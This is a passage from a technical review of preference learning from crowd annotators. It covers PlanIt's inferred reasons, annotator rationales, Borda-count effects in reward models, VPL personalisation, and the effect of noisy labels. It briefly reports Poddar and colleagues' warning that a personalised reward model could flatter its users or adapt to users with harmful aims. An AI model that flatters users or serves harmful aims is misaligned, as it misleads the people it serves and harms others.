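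| Trajectory preference perceptron | Learned from users' corrections to proposed paths | 33% | 34% |
| PlanIt, trained on the same kind of room | Crowd labels | 32% | 19% |
| PlanIt, trained on the other kind of room | Crowd labels | 27% | 17% |

The table only partly supports Jain and colleagues' conclusion that their method, PlanIt, has the lowest error rate and is a better alternative to hand-designed costs. In bedrooms, the version trained on bedrooms did slightly worse than the hand-written rules. Where PlanIt beat the rules, the difference was at most six percentage points, with standard errors of three to six points. The clearest difference is between methods that take people's activities into account and those that only measure distance from objects. The distance-only methods did little better than chance.

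PlanIt did much better than the perceptron in living rooms, but the perceptron learned from a different kind of feedback in fewer rooms. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the latent variable. Doing so would require comparing PlanIt with a version that lacks the variable, for example one that attributes each bad waypoint to the nearest activity.

In both bedrooms and living rooms, models trained on the other kind of room did better. Jain and colleagues suggest that bedrooms are harder to learn from because they contain three activities on average, compared with about two in living rooms. More possible reasons would make each label harder to attribute. But if bedrooms were harder to learn from, a model trained on them should do worse in living rooms than one trained on living rooms, and it did slightly better (17% errors against 19%).

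PlanIt also beat the alternatives on a second measure, which gives higher scores to methods that rank the best paths at the top. Its errors fell as more people supplied labels. In a demonstration without measurements, the researchers then used the learned model on a real PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, in a room where someone was watching football. Without the model, the robot took the shortest path and blocked the screen. They also applied the model to a robot carrying a knife, and it learned that people want the blade to point away from them and stay far from their faces.

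The scores in these tests come from the same crowd as the training labels, so they measure how well PlanIt predicts more labels of the same kind, not whether it inferred the right reasons. Nobody asked the annotators what they had objected to, so a probability such as 0.88 can't be checked against their actual reasons.

### What the latent variable leaves out

PlanIt assigns a reason to each waypoint rather than to each annotator. If one annotator always objects to robots behind her chair and another never does, the model fits one set of curves to both. It would need a latent variable for each annotator to represent a criterion that persists across that person's labels. The model also assigns a reason to each waypoint in a bad segment separately, so a single complaint can receive several reasons.

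The model has no parameter for a careless annotator either. The probabilities in the expectation step add up to one, so the program must attribute every bad waypoint to some activity, even if none of them explains it well. Suppose an annotator marks a random segment as bad, and at one of its waypoints watching has a density of 0.01 and working has a density of 0.005. With the same priors as before, the program attributes the label to watching with probability 0.75.

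Adding a category for unexplained labels would limit the damage. If this category has a prior of 0.1 and a density of 0.05 everywhere, and the other two priors are reduced to 0.54 and 0.36, the random label belongs to watching with probability 0.44 and to the new category with probability 0.41. The earlier label, at the waypoint where watching had a density of 0.5, still belongs to watching with probability 0.87.

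A wrong list of reasons is harder to fix, because the resulting errors are consistent. Suppose annotators object when the robot passes close to a glass cabinet beside the television, and watching is the only activity in the room. PlanIt attributes every complaint to watching. Suppose also that 80 complaints are about the view, at an average of 0.20 of the way from viewer to screen, and 20 are about the cabinet, at 0.90. The average position of all the complaints is then 0.34 instead of 0.20. In other rooms, the robot will avoid floor near the screen that nobody minds it using. It will also drive close to glass cabinets in rooms without a television.

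More labels will not correct for a missing reason, but looking at the labels that fit worst may reveal it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) avoids a fixed list by having a language model propose possible reasons for each pair of responses. These reasons can be real improvements, such as better reasoning, or shortcuts, such as length, but a small edit must be able to add or remove each one. The method explains a reward model's preferences, not people's, but such proposals could still help a developer extend a list of possible annotator intentions.

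Another weakness is that the costs are fitted only to bad segments. Suppose the robot passes one metre behind a working person 100 times and annotators object to 20 passes, while it passes half a metre behind her 15 times and they object to 12. The complaint rate is 20% at one metre and 80% at half a metre, but the model is fitted only to the 20 bad labels at one metre and the 12 at half a metre, so it tends to give the greater distance the higher cost. Jain and colleagues made the paths in their database diverse, which reduces the imbalance. Fitting the model to the good and neutral labels as well would address it more directly.

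### Asking which feature mattered

If Ines, Marek and Joy had each added a few words to their labels, a developer could have told them apart. For example, Ines might have written that A links to the application form, and someone could then have checked whether it does.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, let people choose their reason from a list. Their participants compared two ways for a simulated car to drive, then said which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for their preference. In their model, each feature's contribution is its weight in the reward multiplied by the size of the difference between the two options on that feature, and

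P(she names feature f) = exp(β × contribution of f) / (sum of exp(β × contribution) over all features)

If distance from other cars contributes 2, speed contributes 0.5, the other five features contribute nothing, and β is 1, she names distance about 53% of the time, because each of the other five still has a 7% chance of being named. The program multiplies the probability that she names a given feature by the usual probability of her choice, then updates its estimate of the weights. The formula works as intended only if more of each feature is better, since a negative weight would make a strongly disliked feature the least likely to be named.

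The program learned simulated users' preferences from fewer questions when the users also gave reasons, even if they sometimes named the wrong feature. When they named features at random, the advantage disappeared. Allowing them to answer "I don't know" helped in the one case the researchers tested, but when the program also accounted for such answers when choosing questions, it learned hardly more than from comparisons alone.

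Ten students in a study each answered 20 questions of each type, and later preferred the driving learned from choices with reasons 74% of the time. The students were used to driving and took part in a laboratory, unlike crowd annotators. The comparison also matched the number of questions but not the time taken.

An earlier pilot with a few people suggests that giving reasons also makes their choices more accurate. Their estimated ability, which multiplies the reward gap, was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with a reason. At a gap of 0.5, that increase would raise accuracy from 69% to 94%. But the program that asked for reasons also selected pairs that differed in only a few features, and Basu and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may be easier to judge.

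Stated reasons can also multiply the training data. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) assume that a feature the annotator doesn't mention made no difference to her choice. If she prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, she should still prefer it after the two mushrooms swap weights. When two mushrooms differ in all six features and she names two, the program can swap the other four in every combination to get 15 extra comparisons from one answer.

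In Marek's case, this would move the dead link from A to B and keep his label, so that the reward model stops crediting the link. But if Marek mildly dislikes dead links and didn't mention it because the list mattered more, the swapped pairs will teach the reward model that he doesn't care about them at all. Peng and colleagues add that features of a text are harder to swap than those of a mushroom.

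The researchers tested the idea on 36 people recruited through Prolific, 12 for each type of question. Rewards learned from feature-by-feature preferences and short descriptions became accurate after fewer comparisons than rewards learned from choices alone, especially when few features mattered. The participants were applying scoring rules that the researchers had given them, so they knew exactly what their reasons were, whereas real annotators may not.

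In the same study, people who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took significantly longer than those who only chose a mushroom, but people who compared features and also wrote a description did not. Since writing a description added work, the most likely explanation is that groups of 12 are too small to measure the difference.

In the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), some participants read an explanation before comparing a robot's movements. The explanation named the feature that the questions were meant to clarify, such as a laptop or a person nearby. This makes each answer easier to interpret, but participants may give the feature more weight after reading about it.

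### Marking passages

With long texts, annotators can point to the words they liked or disliked. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators mark passages in pairs of responses, tick reasons from a list and choose the better response. The list had 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The researchers had built it from three other annotators' free-form comments, which made it less likely to omit a common reason.

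The language model that had written the responses then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a comparison in which the new version was preferred to the old one. The two versions differ in only one passage, so training on them is much less likely to reward an unrelated feature.

Human judges compared the trained models, and their choices were converted to Elo scores, which rate each model by its wins and losses. The model trained on rewrites scored 1634, and the one trained on ordinary choices scored 1465. On the usual Elo scale, the first would win about 73% of direct comparisons, though the 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from 4 to 247 points. The rewrites supplied more training pairs than the ordinary choices did, but this explains little of the gain, because the score was still 1620 when the number of pairs was equal.

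The study does not show how much the human reasons contributed, because CH-Wang and colleagues did not have the model criticise and rewrite its own responses without human marks for comparison. They tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and do not know whether the method would improve much stronger ones.

The annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all on exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues note that they did not ask for a complete list, so an annotator might well accept a criticism she hadn't made herself. This explanation is sensible, and it implies that unmentioned features should not be treated as irrelevant.

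### The cost of a reason and its effect on accuracy

Collecting evidence along with labels goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They had annotators highlight the words in a film review that supported their verdict. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, used the idea on Mechanical Turk. Workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search and pasted in two or three sentences to support each judgement. *ER-Test* (2022) also compared labels with and without explanations on Mechanical Turk, and based workers' pay on estimates of how long each would take.

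| Study | What annotators added | Label only | Label with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Marked passages with reasons | 419 seconds per pair | 455 seconds per pair |
| Kutlu and colleagues | Pasted excerpt | 27 seconds (experienced workers) | 29 seconds (experienced workers) |
| Zaidan and colleagues | Several highlights per review | – | About twice as long |
| *ER-Test* | Explanation | $0.25 per item | $0.35 per item |

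The figure for Zaidan and colleagues comes from Kutlu and colleagues, but CH-Wang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that giving reasons adds little burden. Much of the variation probably comes from how much evidence annotators were asked to mark. Zaidan and colleagues wanted enough highlights to make a convincing case, while *ERASER* (2019) had annotators mark all the relevant evidence in a document. This took an average of 5 minutes for a film review, 21 for a passage with a yes-or-no question and 31 for a medical article.

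Asking annotators for a reason adds relatively little time when they spend most of their time reading. But contractors judged the Atari clips in three to five seconds, so taking four more seconds to give a reason would roughly halve the number of labels per hour.

Asking for a reason can improve a label's accuracy enough to justify the extra time. Kutlu and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 700 web pages without asking workers for a supporting excerpt, and five with one. Single judgements were right 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% with one, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated accuracy. The majority of five was right 84% of the time without excerpts and 92% with them, and agreement between workers (kappa) rose from 0.61 to 0.79. A 65% accurate label carries 0.07 bits of information and an 80% accurate one carries 0.28, so experienced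 workers gave about four times as much information per label while taking 7% longer.

This is the best evidence that asking for reasons makes crowd annotators more careful, but it has limits. Both tasks paid $0.05, so some people may have avoided the one that looked like more work, leaving a more willing group to do it. That group was probably not more experienced, since experienced workers did about the same share of both tasks. A relevance judgment is also easier to support with a quotation than a preference is. In *ER-Test*, asking for explanations did not raise agreement on the labels (0.74 without explanations, 0.70 with them), but the researchers had already removed people who made little effort.

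### Careless reasons

Annotators can be careless about reasons too. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) examined CoS-E, a set of crowd-written explanations for answers to common-sense questions. In one part of the data, the sentence "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appeared with 119 of 1,221 answers and was a valid explanation for only one of them. *REV* (2022) also found many of the set's explanations noisy or uninformative. Explanations from a language model supported the answers better but added little new information, so an annotator who pastes in a chatbot's reason may look more careful than one who writes her own.

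Excerpts are easier to check than free text, because a program can confirm that the words occur in the document. Kutlu and colleagues also tried discarding judgements whose excerpts overlapped little with other people's, which raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 92% to 96%. However, the same filters lowered accuracy when Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) applied them to about 25,000 judgements in *Crowd vs. Expert*. With preferences, such a filter would also discard judgements from people who had an unusual but sincere reason.

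Showing the reason to another annotator worked better. When one reviewer saw the first worker's judgement and excerpt and could change the judgement, accuracy was 85%, about the same as a majority vote of five workers who gave no excerpts. One worker had rated a page about dogs for adoption as definitely not relevant to a search for dogs to adopt, but had pasted in a passage inviting readers to give the dogs a home, so the reviewer could see that the rating was a slip.

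A developer can check inferred reasons by asking annotators for their reasons on a sample of labels. In a project like PlanIt, the developer could take a random tenth of the segments labeled bad and ask the annotator which person's activity the robot had disturbed, with "something else" among the answers. When the model gives an activity a probability of 0.88, annotators should name that activity about 88% of the time. Frequent answers of "something else" would show that the list of reasons is incomplete.

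## Modelling annotators who judge by different criteria

Joy, who liked thorough answers in the passport example, would probably choose the longer response to other questions too. Because a criterion like hers stays the same across a person's labels, a model can infer it from all of them together. PlanIt, by contrast, inferred a separate reason for each point on a robot's path. Many of the disputes that Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced to length or format may come from criteria like Joy's.

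### What a single reward model does with disagreement

Suppose response A is better than response B by 1 unit for 60% of annotators and worse by 5 units for the other 40%. If they all vote for the response that is better for them, A wins by 60% to 40%. But the average benefit of choosing A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so B is better on average. However large the minority's loss, a reward model fitted to these votes scores A 0.41 higher than B, the gap at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 60% will prefer A.

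We can learn about the strength of preferences from votes only if people sometimes vote against their own interest. If these annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model with reward gaps of 1 and −5, the majority would choose A 73% of the time and the minority less than 1% of the time. A would get 44% of the votes and lose. If the annotators were twice as good at telling the responses apart, A would win with 53%. More careful voting therefore makes it harder to tell from the votes how much the minority stands to lose.

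In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but is missing from the data, including differences between annotators. They prove that an ordinary reward model fitted to such labels ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the votes against the others.

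The reason is visible in the loss. At the best fit, its derivative with respect to every score is zero. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, this means that for each option a,

Σ P(a preferred to b) = Σ (share of votes for a against b), summed over all other options b

The left side is the model's prediction, which increases with an option's score. The right side is the option's Borda count multiplied by the number of other options. Ranking the options by score must therefore give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

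The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other responses the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a response C, which the majority likes least and the minority ranks between B and A. A gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, an average of 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of annotators still prefer A to B. If the developer had instead added a response that the majority ranks between A and B and the minority ranks last, A would have averaged 80% and B 40%.

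The coffee experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues shows how this affects a trained system. Their simulated drinkers had favourite temperatures of −2.5 and 2.5 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the hot-coffee drinker supplied 60% of the labels. For almost any two temperatures between the favourites, the warmer one therefore gets about 60% of the votes, however far apart the two are. Above 2.5, both drinkers prefer the cooler cup, and below −2.5, both prefer the warmer one. The fitted scores therefore change little between the two favourites and fall steeply outside them, so the system often serves lukewarm coffee.

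The same kind of model can learn two separate preferences if one person holds both. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a single annotator who liked short and long sentences but not medium ones, and the trained language model wrote both short and long sentences. The lukewarm result comes from assuming that one person gave all the labels.

### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning (VPL) gives the reward model an extra input that describes the annotator's criterion. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer that description from a few of the annotator's other labels.

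To predict one of Joy's labels, the program first draws several more of them, for example eight. A neural network called the encoder reads each of these comparisons together with her answer. It summarises them as a normal distribution over a latent variable z, which is a short list of numbers. The distribution's mean is the best guess about her criterion, and its width represents the remaining uncertainty. The program draws a value of z from the distribution and passes it to the reward network along with each response. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

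P(A preferred to B, given z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

Training adjusts both networks to reduce

−log P(her label, given z) + β × KL(encoder's distribution, prior)

The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a prior distribution over everybody's criteria. This term discourages the encoder from storing details that don't help to predict labels. If Joy's eight labels all favour longer responses, training moves her z close to those of other people who chose longer responses, and the reward network learns to score longer responses highly for values of z in that part of the range.

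After a new user answers a few comparisons, the encoder in variational preference learning (VPL) computes z, a vector representing her preferences, without retraining. The policy can also take z as an input, so one policy can behave differently for different people. VPL needs several labels from each person and a record of which labels came from the same person, but no information about age, country or opinions.

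Poddar and colleagues found that the scores for different values of z could have very different scales, which makes it harder to train one policy for everybody. They solved this by replacing each option's score with its average probability of beating each of 1,000 sampled options, given z. This is a Borda count for a single criterion, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

All the annotators in their experiments were simulated. In one task, a robot had to put a bowl in one of five places in a home, depending on the user. An ordinary reward model learned the place that most users preferred, whereas VPL learned a separate ranking for each user. VPL also did better than the alternatives with 100 users. When the program chose the questions that would reveal the most about z, the policy did as well with half as many answers.

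The tests on language models used two datasets. In the first, Pets, two groups of users both like birds best and rabbits least, but they disagree about whether dogs are better than cats. The second came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user chose the response with the higher score for one quality. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choice. DPL is Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which estimates how widely the scores for a response vary but not who holds which view.

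| Test | Ordinary reward model | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons (GPT-2) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only (GPT-2) | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two users (Llama 2, 7 billion parameters) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four users (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

As the top row shows, a developer could easily miss a conflict, because a model that is right 95% of the time gives little sign that it is ignoring one group's taste. The gains on UltraFeedback look larger than they would be with a real crowd. In the two-user test, the researchers removed every comparison on which the users agreed, so any model that ignores who is asking must score about 50%. The questions for identifying users were also favourable. In Pets, they were all about dogs and cats, the only subject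 on which the groups differ. With four users, some questions could not tell certain users apart, and VPL's accuracy was much lower.

In the UltraFeedback experiments, Poddar and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the KL term. These results therefore support conditioning the reward on a person's other labels, but they don't show that the width of the encoder's distribution is a good measure of uncertainty.

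VPL does not seem to reduce accuracy when everyone shares a criterion. With a single simulated user who always chose the more honest response, it was right 77.2% of the time and an ordinary reward model 77.0%. VPL also still beat the other methods when the researchers reversed 25% of the new users' answers that the encoder read, and longer sets of answers helped. With 50% reversed, the answers contained no information and VPL did only as well as the ordinary model. But the researchers reversed these answers after training on clean labels. A real crowd's training labels would contain errors too, and the encoder would have to learn to identify criteria from them.

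The amount of training data is another obstacle. Each of the two UltraFeedback users labelled about 4,000 comparisons, far more than most crowd annotators do. VPL could in principle learn a criterion from many people who each give a few labels, but the language experiments didn't test this. Poddar and colleagues say they had to simulate users because realistic preference data from diverse people did not yet exist at scale.

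### Criteria inferred from the prompt

Other methods infer a criterion from the prompt. *Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that safety should matter less for "how can I kill a Python process" than for "how can I kill someone". Its method, LPC, learns a set of codes, each a list of numbers meant to represent one factor in people's preferences. One small network estimates how much each code matters from the prompt, both responses and the label showing which response won. Another network learns to make the same estimate from the prompt alone. When the language model writes a response, LPC adds the weighted codes to the model's internal state before each word.

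Gong and colleagues added LPC to DPO and two related methods in three language models. Accuracy in ranking 1,000 test comparisons rose in seven of the nine combinations of method and model, by up to 2.6 percentage points, and fell in two, by up to 0.9. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so most individual changes are hard to distinguish from chance, although the general direction is encouraging.

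LPC can't represent Joy's criterion because its only input when it is in use is the prompt. Joy and someone who likes short answers therefore get the same codes if they ask the same question. Gong and colleagues leave differences between people to future work.

They do claim that LPC copes better with noisy labels and conflicting preferences, based partly on a test in which they reversed a share of the training labels and added a special marker to the prompt of every reversed example. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this data, with and without LPC, and tested it on ordinary comparisons. The model did better with LPC at every share of reversed labels, and LPC's lead was larger with half the labels reversed than with none.

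The test shows that LPC can use a marker in the prompt to keep two opposite sets of preferences apart. The marker was also present in training without LPC, so LPC apparently makes better use of it. But the test is not evidence that LPC can detect noise, because nothing marks the prompts of careless annotators or of people with a minority taste. If half the labels were reversed at random without a marker, A and B would each win half the time on every kind of comparison, and no method that uses only the prompt could recover the original preferences.

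Gong and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. For each prompt, they randomly chose which of two qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, determined the preferred response, so the criterion was hard to infer from the prompt. LPC changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.6 percentage points.

A-IPO, short for adaptive intent-driven preference optimization, tries to infer what the user wants and rewards responses that match. In the version that Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe in *A-IPO*, a language model splits the prompt into smaller questions, and the system looks up related facts in Wikipedia and checks them. Another module then predicts the user's intentions. It learns from examples with known intentions, so a developer has to obtain those as well as preference labels. The score of a response becomes

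r(response, intention) + λ × similarity(response, intention)

Wang and colleagues prove that the extra term widens the reward gap in favour of the preferred response whenever that response is closer to the inferred intention. The benefit therefore depends on inferring the right intention. If the original gap is 0.85 and the extra term adds 0.5, the predicted probability of the preferred response rises from 70% to 79%. If the module infers the wrong intention and the term subtracts 0.5, the probability falls to 59%.

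Wang and colleagues tested A-IPO on a benchmark they built of cultural and community preferences. With GPT-2 Large, an older language model, A-IPO had a win rate of 68.1%, compared with 58.6% for DPO. A-IPO's win rate fell to 58.4% when they replaced each inferred intention with the same average one, so the inference seems to account for the gain. With Pythia-2.8B, another small model, the win rate was 41.6% for A-IPO and 31.9% for DPO. A-IPO with the average intention still reached 38.7%, so most of the improvement remained without the inference.

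One of Wang and colleagues' examples asks which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease. They say DPO misses the cultural context and gives the answer that suits the majority. The clue to that context is a name, which is weak evidence about what a particular person believes or drinks, and they acknowledge that wrong inferences could reinforce stereotypes. VPL avoids this risk by asking the user to judge a few comparisons, which takes some of the user's time.

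### Safety standards that annotators share

Annotators who want different things may still agree on what to avoid. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract this shared standard and apply it to new tasks. They assume each annotator's reward has a personal part, such as how fast a robot should run, and a shared part that subtracts a penalty K for every unsafe action.

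If K is large enough, every annotator prefers any safe recording to any unsafe one. For example, if recordings last ten steps and the personal part lies between −1 and 1 at each step, the personal totals of two recordings can differ by at most 20, so a penalty above 20 always outweighs any difference in the personal part. Lin and Brown prove that an ordinary reward model with unlimited data then scores every safe recording above every unsafe one, even though it is given no information about the annotators.

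A developer could add this learned reward to the reward for a new task, but the learned reward also contains the majority's personal taste. Lin and Brown calculate when one group's taste takes over completely. The calculation follows from the Borda count. Suppose there are T recordings, and a group that supplies a share p of the labels ranks one recording above another, with N others in between. That group gives the higher recording a lead of N + 1 places. The other groups can rank it at most T − 1 places lower, so the group is certain to get its way if

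p(N + 1) > (1 − p)(T − 1)

If there are 100 recordings, and at least 50 others lie between any two whose order the groups dispute, a group that supplies more than 66% of the labels is guaranteed to determine the whole ranking. If the groups dispute the order of neighbouring recordings, the guarantee requires more than 99% of the labels. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller share may be enough.

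Lin and Brown also trained reward models on data in which the majority group supplied ten times as many labels as the others. In a running task, the majority preferred a speed of 0 to a speed of 5. These preferences followed set target speeds, which suggests that the annotators were simulated. The reward model scored safe runs above unsafe ones, as predicted, but also overvalued slow runs. If the robot's next task required it to run fast, it would receive conflicting rewards, and the result would depend heavily on how the developer weighted them.

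Lin and Brown combine behaviours instead of rewards. A latent-variable model similar to VPL learns a set of skills from the crowd's labels, each matching something that some annotators want. For a new task, a higher-level policy learns which skill to use at each moment, using only the task reward. Since every skill comes from people who avoid danger, the combination should tend to be safe. They report far fewer safety violations than with the task reward alone, and task performance similar to that of methods with access to the true safety signal. Their method was also less sensitive to unequal numbers of labels. They tested it mainly on standard safety tasks for reinforcement learning, with one preliminary task in the style of a language model.

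The assumption of a shared standard is reasonable for a robot that must stay out of certain areas. It is less convincing for chat responses, since even the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study applied different standards. The method also can't distinguish a shared safety standard from any other shared habit. If nearly all annotators choose responses with links without opening them, all the skills will include adding links. Two skills that are safe separately may also be dangerous together, for example if a robot switches from running fast to turning sharply.

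### Telling a criterion from noise

Suppose a crowd chooses the longer response 60% of the time. Perhaps 60% of its members prefer longer responses and 40% prefer shorter ones, or perhaps everyone prefers longer responses but mistakenly picks the shorter one 40% of the time. If each person gives only one label, both crowds produce the same data, no matter how many people they contain.

Two labels per person are enough to tell whether a 60/40 split comes from taste or error. If it comes from taste, each person favours the same length both times. If it comes from error, a person's two labels match in only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. To make this comparison, the developer needs annotator identifiers, or at least a record of which labels came from the same person.

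Identifying a particular person's group takes more labels. Suppose the groups are equally large and people follow their criterion 80% of the time. One label then identifies a person's group with 80% accuracy, and the majority of five labels does so with 94% accuracy. These labels must come from comparisons on which the groups would choose differently. In Pets, one in six kinds of comparison divides the groups, so a person would need to label about 30 random comparisons to give five useful answers. MultiPref's annotators averaged about 184 labels each, which could be enough for this kind of analysis. Chatbot Arena's early voters gave far too few.

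The annotators' comparisons also have to cover some of the same subjects. If Joy labels only recipes and Ines only legal questions, Joy's choice of longer responses may reflect what recipes need rather than her taste. The evidence is clearest when annotators label the same comparisons, as in Crowd-PrefRL, and the options force a choice between the groups' goals. Different comparisons can also work if the reward model correctly matches those that test the same preference.

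Without annotator identifiers, the only evidence of differing criteria is the pattern of the pooled votes. Suppose hot coffee gets 60% of the votes against lukewarm, and lukewarm gets 60% against cold. If one person following the Bradley–Terry model gave all the labels, hot coffee would get 69% against cold, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). The two coffee drinkers give it only 60%. The gap shows that the one-person model is wrong, but careless labels could also cause it. Votes between two cups that are both hotter than either drinker likes are better evidence, because the two drinkers nearly always agree on them, while careless annotators would still make mistakes.

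Dumoulin and colleagues used this kind of pattern to separate the drinkers. They made two copies of the starting model, with tiny random differences so that the copies could diverge, and treated each vote as coming from one copy or the other. After training, each copy matched one drinker. The researchers had to specify in advance that there were two groups, but a developer with a real crowd would not know the number of groups.

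The same approach failed on language. One simulated annotator judged sentences by a model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and the other by a model trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. The researchers collected 32,768 comparisons of sentences drawn from a third model, trained on all lengths under 50 tokens. They don't explain the failure, but the data were probably too sparse. That many comparisons cover a temperature scale densely, but few sentences are likely to appear twice, so the program can't directly check how votes on the same sentences fit together, as it can with hot, lukewarm and cold temperatures. Dumoulin and colleagues call finding groups without identifiers an open problem, and suggest recording who gave each label or using information that predicts people's views, such as age or location.

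Even a well-separated group of annotators may share only a habit, such as clicking the left side of the screen. To find out whether they share a real preference, the developer has to look at what their choices have in common and ask some of them for their reasons.

### What annotation is for

A developer who knows that 60% of annotators sincerely prefer A and 40% prefer B still can't use statistics alone to decide which response the system should give. Coyne argues that the answer depends on why the developer asked annotators, and distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act on it even if the developer disagrees.

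| Role of annotators | Whom to choose | How to check their labels | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels or between annotators | Treat it as noise and usually take the majority |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Compare annotators with one another | A majority verdict may be justified |
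| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Don't expect agreement | Keep the share of votes, possibly weighted by group |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Don't expect agreement | Majority rule by default, though fairness may call for weights |

How to handle the 60–40 split depends on which role the annotators have. If they are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule the majority whenever they think it is wrong. If the question is factual and most annotators are better than chance, a large majority is strong evidence, and the minority is probably mistaken. If the question is what the community thinks, the answer is the split itself, and a label that records only "A" misreports it. Under the authority view, A wins, unless fairness justifies giving the minority more weight, for example because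 its loss is much larger. Comparisons don't record the size of the loss, so a developer who wants to account for it has to ask about it.

Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has any authority. The case for annotators' authority depends on a group that represents the population and a developer that has accepted the group's right to decide, much as a government may set up an independent agency. Few crowds meet these conditions. When a few people supply most of the labels, as they did at one stage in Bai and colleagues' project, a majority of them has no claim to speak for the public. Developers who hire whoever is available can more easily defend the labels as an extension of their own judgement or as evidence, and should then check them accordingly.

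Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and treating each according to its purpose. In the passport example, whether the link works is a question of fact, and one person who opens it can outweigh any number of votes. The designers should decide whether the response follows company policy. The preferred length is a matter of taste, and averaging opposite preferences may produce a response that suits nobody.

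Personalised models such as VPL remove the need to settle questions of taste for everybody, but they are less suitable when a response affects people other than the user. Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could flatter its users or adapt to those with harmful aims, and suggest letting designers specify subjects on which it should not adapt. The developer still needs a single standard for those subjects, and has to decide whether it should come from the designers, experts or a representative group.

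## Training when the wrong labels cannot be traced to a person

Many datasets have only one label per comparison and no annotator identifiers, which rules out most of the methods described so far. The developer can still use a loss that allows for wrong labels, look for labels that contradict the rest of the data, or make the system depend less on the labels.

### What random flips do to the rewards

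Suppose error-free annotators would prefer A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. If a random 20% of labels come out reversed, A wins only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them, and the reward model infers a gap of 1.05. In general, if p is the true probability and ε is the flip rate,

observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Random flips move every probability towards 50%, but none crosses it as long as the flip rate ε is below 50%. The option that would win most of the labels without flips therefore still wins most of them. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the whole ranking also stays the same. This is because an ordinary reward model then ranks options by their average share of the votes, and random flips change all these averages by the same formula, which keeps their order.

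The sizes of the gaps are less robust. With 20% flips, no option can win more than 80% of the labels, so the inferred gap can't exceed 1.39, however large the true gap is. This affects the policy, which is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the earlier model. When β is 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 9 if the gap is 2.20, but by only 2.8 if it is 1.05. Lowering β makes the policy respond more strongly to all gaps, but it doesn't restore the large gaps, which flips compress the most.

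*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured this shrinkage by training reward models on Bai and colleagues' dataset with up to half of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the models' accuracy at picking the preferred response by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% halved the average reward gap in the small model DeBERTa, and reversing about 33% halved it in the larger Gemma-2-2B. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the shrinkage.

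In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84% on the benchmark RewardBench after training on the original labels, 80% when a quarter of the labels were random, and 76% when half were. A random label is right about half the time, so roughly 25% of the labels were wrong when half were random.

Policies may suffer more than these figures suggest. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on simulated robots, which found that performance can become much worse when 10% of the labels are wrong. For language models, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which raising the error rate by ten percentage points could lower win rates by tens of points.

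### Errors that favour one feature

Annotators who judge at a glance may favour longer responses. Suppose they wrongly choose the longer response 40% of the time when the shorter one is better, and make no other errors. If the shorter response is better in half of all cases, 20% of the labels are wrong, as before.

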